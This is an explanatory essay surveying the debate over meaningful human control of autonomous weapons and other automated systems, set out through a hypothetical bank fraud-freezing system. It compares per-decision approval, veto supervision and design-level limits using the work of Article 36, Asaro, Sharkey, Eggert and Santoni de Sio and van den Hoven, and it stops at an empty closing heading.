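# Does meaningful human control need a human judgment on each decision, or a supervisor able to intervene?

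## What does each side require, and where did the dispute begin?

Meaningful human control is the degree and kind of control that people must keep over an automated system for its use to be lawful or ethical. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by an operator. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers now argue in much the same terms about other systems, from self-driving cars to software that scores defendants for a judge. They disagree about what the control must consist of, though hardly anyone defends having no human control at all.

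Some people hold that a person must assess and approve each consequential action before it takes effect (per-decision judgment). A consequential action is one that can seriously harm someone or is hard to undo, such as an attack or the freezing of an account. Others hold that control can also lie in how people build, test, limit and authorise a system beforehand (design-level control), and in a supervisor who can step in while it runs but seldom does (standing supervisory readiness). On their view, a system can be under control even if it takes many consequential actions that nobody approved individually.

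### A phrase from 2013

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered circulation with *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 that criticised the UK government. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was hard to reconcile with that promise. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and said it was "only a small technical step" from this to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the controlling system properly applied international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Article 36 concluded that a promise of "human control" meant little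 without specifying how much control, and over what. It proposed meaningful human control "over individual attacks".

That came with three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was chosen, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

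Article 36 also anticipated the reply that some human would set certain parameters of any autonomous weapon's mission. The group accepted this but said it was "clearly not sufficient" on its own. Two months later, Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, made the same argument in the House of Commons. He reassured the House that although a few defensive systems could already run in automatic mode, a person always set the parameters of that mode (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

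Even so, the group never asked for a decision on every shot. It accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but objected to a weapon that carries out several attacks, because it held that each attack needs its own timely assessment of target, context and effects. It did not condemn the ship-mounted guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, but it criticized British doctrine for giving no guidance on how tightly to define their targets, area and running time. The founding text of per-decision judgment therefore left some room for interpreting what counts as one decision.

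Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, noted that the phrase had already become a major theme by May 2014, when the parties to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their first talks on autonomous weapons. They warned that without a definition it risked being a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Some of that vagueness was deliberate. Heather Roff worked on the concept from 2014 with Richard Moyes of Article 36, who coined the phrase. Ten years later, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she recalled that Moyes privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table.

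Roff and Moyes tried to define meaningful human control in a 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They started from two premises: that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts, without understanding why, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. These premises are easy to accept because they exclude the two extremes and leave everything between them open. By September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states had endorsed a joint statement advocating meaningful human control, while a British defence publication used the phrase "appropriate human oversight" and NATO used "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

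The United States had a formula of its own some months before Article 36's 2013 paper. Since November 2012 a Pentagon directive, number 3000.09, has required designers to leave commanders and operators able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Department of Defense kept those words when it updated the directive in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains how loosely they fit. An American government paper of 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons, between theatres of war and even between functions of one weapon. Nor does judgment mean manual control. It means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The directive accordingly covers weapons that select and engage targets with no further human intervention after activation,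 and subjects them to testing and senior review without banning them. (All this describes the 2023 text. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026 that President Trump had ordered a revision by early September.)

Roff argues in her 2024 essay that human control always meant processes and rules that people create, not a person firing each shot, and that the American wording, "appropriate levels", means essentially the same thing. That is hard to reconcile with her own 2016 paper, in which she and Moyes wrote that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to, and that each attack needs human legal judgment. Their standard requires human control over every single attack, a minimum that "appropriate levels" does not set. American diplomats do not treat the terms as interchangeable. In March 2026, as the Lieber Institute's *Human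 Responsibility Retained* (2026) recounts, they refused the words "human control" in talks where over 70 states backed a binding standard.

### Gates and switches

Military writers also describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. These terms are convenient but ambiguous. In American usage, a missile that guides itself after launch still has a human in the loop if an operator selected the target or group of targets. In computer science, the same words can describe somebody who labels training data, or a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring algorithm. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose replacing the spatial terms with a causal question: would the process produce its output without this person?

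A person is in the loop if the process would not produce outputs without them. They are on the loop if the process produces outputs without them by default, but they can prevent, change or override those outputs. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

In a hypothetical case, a bank's software flags 1,000 accounts a day for suspected fraud. Freezing an account can stop a theft, but it can also leave an innocent customer unable to pay the rent. The bank has one officer to oversee the freezes and could use that officer in several ways. In version A, the software freezes an account only after the officer approves. In version B, every freeze takes effect after ten minutes unless the officer stops it. In version C, the software freezes accounts at once, within limits the officer set that morning, such as a maximum account balance and a two-day limit on each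 freeze.

Suppose the officer falls ill at noon and nobody notices. In version A, no account can be frozen without the officer, so the freezes stop and thieves empty some accounts that the bank could have saved. In versions B and C, the freezes continue as before, including the mistaken ones.

On an ordinary day, though, A and B might look identical. The same officer could read the same files and let the same freezes through. Engineers have long graded automation on a scale that puts the two arrangements on neighbouring steps. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux object that the scale hides a change in kind. Shortening the veto window from ten minutes to ten seconds makes the officer's job harder, but the officer still has a veto. Going from approval to veto changes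 the effect of doing nothing, which blocks a freeze in A and lets it through in B. The officer is therefore a cause of every freeze in A, but becomes a cause in B only by stepping in, because the other freezes would have happened anyway.

Baum and Laux sort correction from outside the process into three forms, according to when it happens. Synchronous correction, which includes Version B, happens during operation, while there is still time to affect the output. The length of the delay doesn't matter. If a bank held all its freezes until an optional evening review, correction would still be synchronous as long as the reviewer could act before the freezes took effect and they went ahead if the reviewer did nothing.

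Asynchronous correction happens after decisions have taken effect. The officer reads last week's log, sees that the software keeps freezing the accounts of students who receive money from abroad, and has the threshold changed. The change helps next week's students, but not those who have already spent days without their money.

Anticipatory correction means setting in advance the boundaries within which the system may act, as the officer does in version C. Baum and Laux require that the person be able to observe how the system behaves in its actual setting and revise the limits accordingly. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as ordinary design. The officer in C, who sets new limits each morning with the previous day's results available, meets this condition. An engineer who fixed the same limits permanently at installation would not, and the bank would have only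 design-level control. Baum and Laux consider anticipatory correction different in character from the other two forms because the person judges whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough, not whether a given decision was acceptable.

The classification also depends on what counts as the process. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The same driver has a different role in each function. Likewise, if the bank's software cannot start its day until the officer has entered the limits, the officer is a gate for the day's run as a whole but for none of the 1,000 freezes in it. A defender of version C can therefore truthfully say that a human authorised what happened, even though a critic would also be right that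 no human authorised the freeze on this customer's account.

### Live power or prior limits

People who reject per-decision judgment hold two different positions, labeled B and C here, though they often write as if they shared one. Some want a person who can still stop the system once it is running. Others think it is enough for people to set sound limits before it starts.

The weapons literature contains both, sometimes in one text. Horowitz and Scharre point out that at least 30 countries have defensive systems against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft. Humans control these systems without approving each target. They set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the system, and watch it in real time so they can turn it off. This is close to version B, although switching off the whole system is less precise than stopping one freeze. Yet Horowitz and Scharre reject a demand from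 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts, that there must always be a means of quickly suspending an attack. They answer that no one could ever call back a thrown rock, and that a trained operator who knows how a missile behaves has effective control over its use even if nobody can recall it after launch. For weapons like that, all the control comes before release, as in version C.

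Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military AI and international law, goes further in that direction in an essay for the Modern War Institute. She accepts that requiring approval would amount to meaningful human control, but thinks it would sacrifice the speed that makes autonomy worth having. She also finds supervision alone inadequate, because it falls short of the "positive action" in Article 36's list and because human attention flags. She looks instead to control at earlier stages, by the developers who set the bounds of the system's behaviour and the planners who decide whether to send it into a city or a desert, but she does not say that this is enough. The American directive combines the two ideas. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and an area that match the commander's intentions or, if it cannot, to break off or obtain further input from an operator.

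The two views need separate defences. Suppose the bank's software starts freezing the wages of a hospital's entire staff, with each account well within the limits. The officer in version B can stop it, but the officer in version C, if the bank has provided nothing else, finds out the next day. The argument that a human can always step in therefore does not support C. C has the advantage when events move too fast for a person to follow, as with the car's emergency braking, because a limit set beforehand still holds when a veto would be useless.

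### Empty approvals and unused vetoes

None of these arrangements guarantees that the human does anything worthwhile. Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. This person is in the loop by the causal test, because the weapon fires only when the button is pressed, but knows nothing about the target and decides nothing. Horowitz and Scharre compare this person with a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too distant to see. The pilot also relies on information from machines and presses a button, but knows about the weapon and the situation and can judge whether this particular shot is lawful and sensible.

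An unused veto raises the opposite puzzle, because an attentive supervisor who watches a sound decision go through makes no causal difference to it. Baum and Laux argue that the watching still matters, because the supervisor would have responded differently to a bad decision. They count someone as an overseer only if that person is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and is in a position to do so. They conclude that good supervision may protect people better than perfunctory approval, and they also apply this conclusion to European law. The comparison is fair but limited, because it pairs good supervision with poor approval. An officer in version A who really studied each freeze would be a harder test of their view.

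It is hard to tell from outside whether a bank's officer exercises real control over the freezes. The log for version A contains 1,000 approvals whether the officer studied the files or clicked through them. The log for version B may contain no vetoes because every freeze was correct or because the officer was away. In version C, this morning's limits may match yesterday's because the officer checked them and found them sound, or because the officer just copied them. An auditor would have to find out what information the officer had, how much time they had to use it, and what would have happened to a bad freeze.

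## Why would each consequential action need its own human judgment?

Approving actions one at a time is slow, and people can do it badly. Those who still insist on it cite the law of war, the dignity of the person affected, and the way people think when a machine gives them an answer. Some of these arguments would weaken if machines became good enough. Christof Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, separated the question "can they do it?", meaning whether autonomous weapons can follow the rules of war, from the question "should they do it?"

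### Rules that need interpreting

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, developed the legal argument at length. In outline, Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, reasons as follows:

1. An attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.
2. Both duties require somebody to interpret a particular situation, which no rule written in advance can do.
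3. The law places these duties on human beings. A commander may pass them to another responsible person but not to a machine.
4. So a human must determine that lethal force is legitimate "in each and every case".

The argument depends largely on its second premise. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, which the Red Cross defines with three tests. The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or protected people, the harm must follow in one causal step, and the purpose of the act must be to help one side against the other. A villager who shoots at soldiers meets the first two tests. But if the soldiers were unlawfully attacking the villager's family, the shot was self-defence, so it fails the third test and the villager stays protected. A camera might record the same thing either way. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because it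 means weighing lives against military aims, and neither has a fixed value. The duty to take precautions also supports the premise, because it includes calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and nobody can know that in advance.

Article 36 made a similar case to governments when its director, Thomas Nash (2014), said in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014* that the law requires commanders to make "deliberative case by case judgements" about individual attacks. Human Rights Watch has argued more cautiously that telling civilians from combatants and weighing harm against advantage take human qualities that "would be difficult to replicate in machines", in a passage quoted by the philosopher Linda Eggert (2024) in *Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'*. That is a prediction about engineering that could turn out wrong, and Asaro's third premise does not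 depend on it.

Opponents deny that third premise. As Lena Trabucco notes in her Modern War Institute essay, the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control. It requires every means and method of warfare to comply with the rules, so a weapon that complied would not be illegal just because it lacked a human judge. Asaro argues that the requirement is implicit and compares it to due process. Defendants have a right to question whether a rule fits their case and to appeal to human understanding. A program that replaced the judge would take away those rights, no matter how good its verdicts were.

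The comparison fits decisions about bank accounts better than decisions in war. Nobody hears an enemy soldier's side before shooting, and the law allows attacks on soldiers simply because they are soldiers. A customer whose account is frozen has a case to make, and Asaro suggests that similar arguments might apply to automated detention, eviction and foreclosure.

Armies also attack targets nobody has seen. A gun crew shells map coordinates miles away, and a mine explodes under whoever treads on it. Asaro admits that mines, certain guided missiles and some automatic defences are precursors of autonomous weapons. Roff and Moyes accept that people have only limited control over some existing military systems, and ask how far current practice should shape what the world expects in future.

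The shelling fits easily into Asaro's argument, because somebody judged that place a lawful target before firing, and none of the four steps requires seeing it. How long such a judgment remains valid, and how many targets it can cover, is a separate dispute. But nobody judges whether the mine's victim is a lawful target. Asaro can point to the international ban on landmines, which suggests that many states came to see something wrong with them. Missile defences are harder to fit into his argument. He would let negotiators debate whether to exempt them from a treaty, presumably because they shoot at missiles and not at people. Yet they can mistake an aircraft for a missile, so distinction matters there too. If the exemption is right, the legal argument has not shown that every use of force needs its own judgment.

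Speed raises the same problem in computer networks. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, has little doubt that a well-informed person who approves every action is in control. But she thinks that requiring this in cyber defence, where attacks happen faster than people can respond, would be "a dangerous impediment". In her view, meaningful human control may add to the existing humanitarian rules but must never undermine them. On that view, approval should not be required if waiting for it would leave more civilians dead.

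Eggert objects to the legal argument on the grounds that even if human control guaranteed that every attack was lawful, the law would still permit some killing that she considers wrong, such as the foreseen deaths of civilians in pursuit of an unjust aim. Nash had already recognised part of this problem when he told governments that complying with the rules was not enough, because the principles of humanity behind them call for "deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks". A commander who reasons that way might refuse to give a lawful but wicked order, but might also give it after careful thought.

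### Killing without understanding

The dignity argument holds that nobody should be killed unless whoever decides to kill them can grasp what a life is worth, and that a machine cannot grasp this. On this view, a machine's decision to kill wrongs even a lawful target whom a soldier would have shot anyway, so the argument does not depend on machines making mistakes. Human Rights Watch adds that autonomous weapons would rely on algorithms that "reduce people to data points". Heyns applied the idea to policing, where he called using unmanned systems to deliver force an "affront to human dignity" (quoted in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems*, 2018).

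A customer who cannot pay the rent because a bank froze their account may have a milder form of the same complaint as a person targeted by a weapon, that no one considered their case. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, find this worry about dignity in healthcare, finance and vehicles as well as in weapons.

In war, though, human soldiers often don't consider each person's case either. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whose reply Eggert discusses, argues that the people who program a weapon decide that it will attack enemy combatants, and the machine only picks which ones. A soldier who shoots someone for being an enemy combatant acts on the same basis, so Leveringhaus sees no special insult in the machine's choice. Eggert answers that soldiers are at least able to appreciate the value of a life, whether or not they do.

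Her answer saves the dignity argument but weakens its link to per-decision judgment. If dignity requires only that a human with the right capacities made the decision, a bored officer clicking "approve" is enough. If it requires that someone really considered the person, much ordinary warfare also fails, including shelling map coordinates. The demand for real consideration makes most sense in policing, where officers are supposed to respond to what a suspect is doing, not to which side the suspect is on.

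Human beings can also violate dignity on purpose. Eggert observes that a sadist may understand what a life is worth and enjoy taking it, while robots feel no anger, vengefulness or panic. She concludes that human control does not guarantee dignity, though replacing soldiers with machines might only swap one kind of violation for another. She suggests that defenders of human control may have a narrower concern, that whoever causes a death should be able to feel guilt or regret for it, which makes sense only if that person had some control over what happened.

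Others would judge the weapon by its conduct. Kahn (2022) argues in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* that a weapon meets a basic standard of respect if and only if it acts as a responsible combatant would. Testing would then determine whether any weapon can do so. Amanda Sharkey (2018) objects to autonomous weapons herself but advises critics not to rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons compromise dignity too.

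Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of dispassion*, avoid some of these difficulties by looking at the killers as well as the victims. They argue that autonomous violence dehumanises those who carry it out, partly by making killing routine, and so erodes their moral restraint. Their argument gives the same reason to condemn careless killing by people and by machines. It also applies to an officer who approves strikes all day as a matter of routine.

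Autonomous weapons might save lives. If they killed fewer civilians, Eggert notes, both those who want a human to decide and those who want fewer deaths could appeal to dignity. Asaro thinks nobody has to choose between human decisions and fewer deaths, because a machine that is better at telling civilians from combatants can advise a soldier, who then decides. That would keep much of the benefit, provided there is time to consult the soldier and the soldier thinks about the advice.

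### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a robotics researcher who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, doubted that soldiers would stop to judge whether a target is lawful unless somebody designed the system to make them. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he distinguished fast, automatic thinking, which serves for cycling or tennis, from slow, deliberate thinking. Judging a target's lawfulness requires deliberate thinking, which stress and time pressure easily disrupt.

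Fast thinking can lead people to misjudge targets. They suppress doubt and invent stories to connect scraps of information, so they may mistake villagers loading muckrakes onto a truck for fighters loading rifles. They also fail to consider evidence they don't have, so they may think a man firing a rifle is hostile because they haven't looked around and seen the wolf among his goats. And they favour whatever answer is already available, including a computer's. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking is called automation bias.

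Sharkey then grades five ways of sharing the work:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. This is his ideal. The person knows the target area as it is at that moment, can react if something changes, and has time to consider whether the attack is necessary and what else it might hit.
2. A program lists possible targets and a person chooses among them. Sharkey could accept this if the person really deliberates. A ranked list worries him, because a hurried operator will tend to take the top item.
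3. A program selects one target and a person must approve it before the attack. He rejects this.
4. A program selects a target and attacks unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. He rejects this too.
5. A program selects and attacks with no human involvement. This is an autonomous weapon, and he rejects it outright.

Sharkey rejects level three because of automation bias, even though the person there is in the loop, like the bank officer who approves each freeze. He cites an experiment in which the engineer M. L. Cummings tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate.

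His second argument against level four is based on the law of war rather than psychology. The law favours protecting civilians, but a veto system tends towards attack when the operator is unsure or not paying attention. He illustrates the result of hurried vetoes with the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three aircrew. Asaro would let negotiators consider exempting missile defences of this kind.

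Sharkey judges level three more harshly than his evidence warrants. Cummings showed that approval can fail when the machine is wrong, but did not show that nobody can approve thoughtfully. Sharkey accepts level two if the operator has time and attention to deliberate, and the same condition could apply at level three, where the operator approves a single proposed target. Asaro would apparently allow that, since he asks for human review by someone with training, information and time. He dismisses only the person rushed through a stream of targets, who "may be no better than an automaton". Experiments are needed to find out how many approvals a person can give before reaching that state.

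The psychology also fails to show that the judgment must be human, because it only supports slow judgment over fast judgment. A frightened soldier at level one could mistake muckrakes for rifles with no computer present. To show that a human must judge, Sharkey needs the legal argument, the dignity argument, or evidence that machines would do worse.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) keep a slightly modified version of the five levels but replace the idea that the same levels are always acceptable with "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks. The "then" part states which level of control the law would require for that use. A ship's missile defence and a drone over a city could then face different requirements. Whoever writes the rules would also have to settle part of the argument about how much control is needed.

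### If machines were better

Asaro would require a human to review each use of lethal force even if a weapon could distinguish civilians from combatants more reliably than the best soldiers in every setting where it had been tried. He says explicitly that no level of performance would make an automated process an acceptable replacement for human judgment about someone's rights. For him, that judgment is valuable in itself, or is at least part of what makes a killing lawful.

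Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two legal scholars who oppose a ban, complained that people simply accept this kind of principle or don't. Asaro's defence is that he found it in the law, not in his intuitions, so the principle is only as strong as his reading of the law. He also has to accept any extra deaths a human causes when there is no time for a machine to advise and the human to decide.

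Eggert argues that if a person must judge each target after someone has switched the weapon on, the weapon is no longer autonomous in the usual sense, so a demand for meaningful human control becomes a demand to ban autonomous weapons. Campaigners may not object to that. Article 36's *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014) openly called for a treaty to require control over individual attacks and thereby prohibit weapons without it. Eggert doesn't reject human control, but she thinks people expect too much of it, including as a basis for responsibility, since a state can owe victims compensation even when no individual is to blame.

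Other people want a human judgment because machines are not yet good enough. The story of Stanislav Petrov, which Eggert retells, is often persuasive for this reason. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch, and Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If the system had been more reliable than Petrov, the same story would support trusting it instead.

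The reliability view came up in a 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon during a contract negotiation. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), refused to remove two restrictions on military use of its models, one of which covered fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. He also called the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital.

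Amodei argued differently for the other restriction, which covered mass surveillance of Americans. He called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that would apply however well the software worked. He did not raise a similar objection to machines that kill.

The Pentagon did not defend removing humans either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, but he insisted on using Anthropic's model "for all lawful purposes". "Human involvement" is a loose phrase that might cover a commander who sets a weapon's limits in the morning. Much of the quarrel was about who should set the rules. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control" the military,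 as Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported. One court has since ruled for the company, in August, as ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported, and another ruled against it in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

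People who hold the reliability view need to say how good is good enough, and compared with whom. They cannot assume that adding a person always helps in the meantime, because a review of over a hundred studies, cited by Wilson and colleagues, found that where AI outperformed people, combining the two lowered performance. If they do name a threshold, someone will have to test the system against it and decide where it may run without individual approvals, and that decision is a form of design-level control.

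## Why would good design and a supervisor able to intervene be enough?

People who certify a system to run without individual approvals claim to control actions they will never see. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, argue that control does not mean doing something at the decisive moment. They draw their account of control from the debate about free will, which asks what it takes for people to control their own actions.

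### From free will to machines

Compatibilists, unlike some other philosophers, think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, such as their genes and circumstances. In 1998, the compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that responsibility requires "guidance control". An agent has guidance control over an action if the action comes from a decision-making mechanism that is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

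A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a fairly wide range of circumstances, a strong reason to act differently would change what the person does. An agoraphobic may see someone in the street who needs help, agree that they ought to go out, and still stay indoors. The phobia overrides a reason the agoraphobic fully accepts, so they lack guidance control. The test is what the mechanism would do if the reasons were different. The person doesn't have to be able to bring those circumstances about.

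The ownership condition excludes people who reason well enough but have been brainwashed or manipulated. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility in this way. They chose to let the coin determine the outcome, so they can't blame it afterwards.

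So a person can own a decision that a device made. A coin is a poor device because the reasons for a choice don't affect how it lands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a device that does respond to reasons. They treat a machine that someone acts through as part of that person's decision-making mechanism, and apply both conditions to the person and the machine together. Compatibilism allows this step. If responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causes, handing any decision to a machine would end the person's responsibility for it.

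### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition applies the idea of responsiveness to reasons to machines. It requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that people know something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Similarly, a targeting system tracks the presence of children if it would report them when they are there and would not when they aren't. It must also respond to why children matter to the people using it, so that a report of children changes what the weapon does.

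Correct answers don't prove that a system is tracking. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. More tests on similar photographs would not have exposed the fault, so testers have to vary the circumstances deliberately to show that a system tracks.

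Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which allows responsibility to be traced back to an earlier action. A drunk driver who hits someone may have been unable to control the car at that moment, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, the responsibility would trace back to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to chains of several people and machines. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them answerable for those effects.

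Neither condition requires anyone to act while the system is running. Tracking depends on how the system would behave if things were different, which its builders can secure beforehand. The tracing condition exists for cases in which someone made the decisive choice earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that "being in control does not necessarily require the act of direct controlling", in reply to Asaro, who thinks a human must decide to start each attack and must make that decision close to the time it happens.

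They did not claim that the weapons of 2018 were acceptable. They agreed with Asaro and Sharkey that such machines could not reliably tell an ordinary civilian from one who had joined the fighting, and concluded that a weapon which started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would be outside meaningful human control. They also rejected a more relaxed view, which they attribute to an author named Roorda, that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's existing targeting procedures. Requiring a general to weigh many factors before sending out an autonomous weapon does not make the general able to weigh them. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, had listed such factors, including the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can obey the law in that particular place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the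 enemy could hijack its software, and how well its operators are trained.

### The three versions of the bank

The bank has reasons both to stop thieves from emptying accounts and to let innocent customers pay their rent. The relevant facts are whether a payment is fraudulent and what a freeze would do to this customer.

In version A, the officer must approve each freeze. Suppose the software flags students because they receive money from abroad, and the officer, who is tired, approves every freeze it proposes. One student's file shows that the money is a monthly allowance from a parent, but the officer would approve the freeze whatever the file showed. The system fails tracking even with a human in the loop, because whether a freeze happens doesn't depend on any reason for or against it.

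Version C can pass, but the officer's morning limits aren't enough on their own. A maximum balance and a two-day cap reduce the harm of a wrongful freeze, but they apply to both thieves and students and don't help the software tell them apart. The bank would have to build software that gives weight to two years of regular allowances, test it on deliberately difficult cases, and have it lift a freeze when customers prove who they are. The bank could also change the conditions the software works in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might remain under control if it had a separate lane. Similarly, the bank could let rent payments leave a frozen account, so the software would seldom face the hardest cases.

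In version B, the officer's veto is part of the mechanism, so a system with mediocre software can still be tracking if the officer reliably catches its mistakes within the ten minutes. After the officer falls ill at noon, tracking depends on the software alone, and a system that was tracking at eleven o'clock may no longer be doing so.

Version C could track well and still fail tracing. Its engineers know that the software sometimes misreads students' accounts, but they assume the officer's limits will prevent any harm. The officer accepts responsibility for the freezes but, after a short training course, believes the software almost never errs. Tracing requires one person to both understand the software's errors and accept responsibility for the freezes, and here neither the engineers nor the officer do both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers and military commanders in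 this position and conclude that it produces a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm. Training the officer properly would fix the tracing failure without adding any approvals.

### Whose reasons?

The bank, its officer, its customers and the legislature may all want different things from the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a system respond to human reasons. It may ignore its operator and still be under control if it responds well enough to the reasons of designers, lawmakers or someone else along the chain. In their example, a self-driving car must obey the traffic rules set by public authorities but need not follow a driver's own interpretation of them.

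Their treatment of weapons is harder to reconcile with this. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They say both conditions are met because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly culpable. Part of their point is that people can be fully in control of something wicked. But it's unclear why the commander's reasons are the relevant ones when the driver's are not. They accept that people with different values may disagree about whether a system tracks the relevant reasons. So an auditor who cares most about the bank's losses might pass version C, while one who cares most about tenants might fail it.

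The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp took up this question with engineers, designers and computer scientists in *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti, Aizenberg and colleagues). They ask how to define "the relevant human" in a given situation, and answer that designers must work it out for each setting through interviews and workshops with the people affected, then write down the result before the system runs. One of their examples is software that scores job applicants from video interviews. The employer wants more applicants and less discrimination, while the applicants may want control over how they present themselves. The method gives designers a way to discover whose reasons are relevant but no rule for ranking them, so somebody still has to decide how much each counts.

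### Four properties to build in

The group was mainly trying to turn tracking and tracing into something engineers could use. They propose that a system under meaningful human control should have four properties:

1. It has an explicit moral operating domain and stays inside it. Car makers already define the roads and weather in which automated driving may operate. The group adds moral limits to the practical ones, because what a system can do is not always what it ought to do, just as a hammer can be a weapon but shouldn't be. Geofencing, which confines a vehicle to a set area, is one way to enforce part of such a domain.
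2. The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. A car is dangerous if its driver thinks the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge.
3. The people responsible have the ability and the authority to control the system. Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does with the people who made the relevant decisions. Those people should know at the time that they are morally responsible, and investigators should be able to work back from any outcome to the decisions behind it.

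The hiring software has a human in charge and still lacks most of this. The employer sets a passing score, as the officer in version C sets a maximum balance, and the software then compiles the list of successful candidates. Neither employer nor candidate gets any explanation of the scores. The software was trained on interviews with current employees and their performance reviews, and it infers traits such as creativity from facial expressions and tone of voice. An employer who doesn't know what the software's "creative" rating means can hardly judge the effect of the passing score.

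Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that their fourth property may be stricter than the original tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required a person with the right understanding. The fourth property also requires records that let others find that person. Under it, tracing is lost if nobody can readily identify the link to that person, even when everyone involved acted responsibly.

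The third property changes the theory more. It requires that people be able to influence the system "throughout its operation" and bring it back within its moral limits. An officer who sets limits in the morning and can't be reached until the next day does not meet that requirement, however good the limits are. Version B would meet it if the officer had the time and information to use the veto, because the authority to intervene doesn't count without the ability to do so. The group's examples of people who have the authority but lack the ability are a driver whose car warns them at the last second and a manager who just signs off on the software's recommendations.

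The group derived these properties by reasoning from the two conditions and discussing examples. That makes them a plausible checklist, but it is not evidence that banks or armies that adopted them would harm fewer people.

### Judgment instead of control

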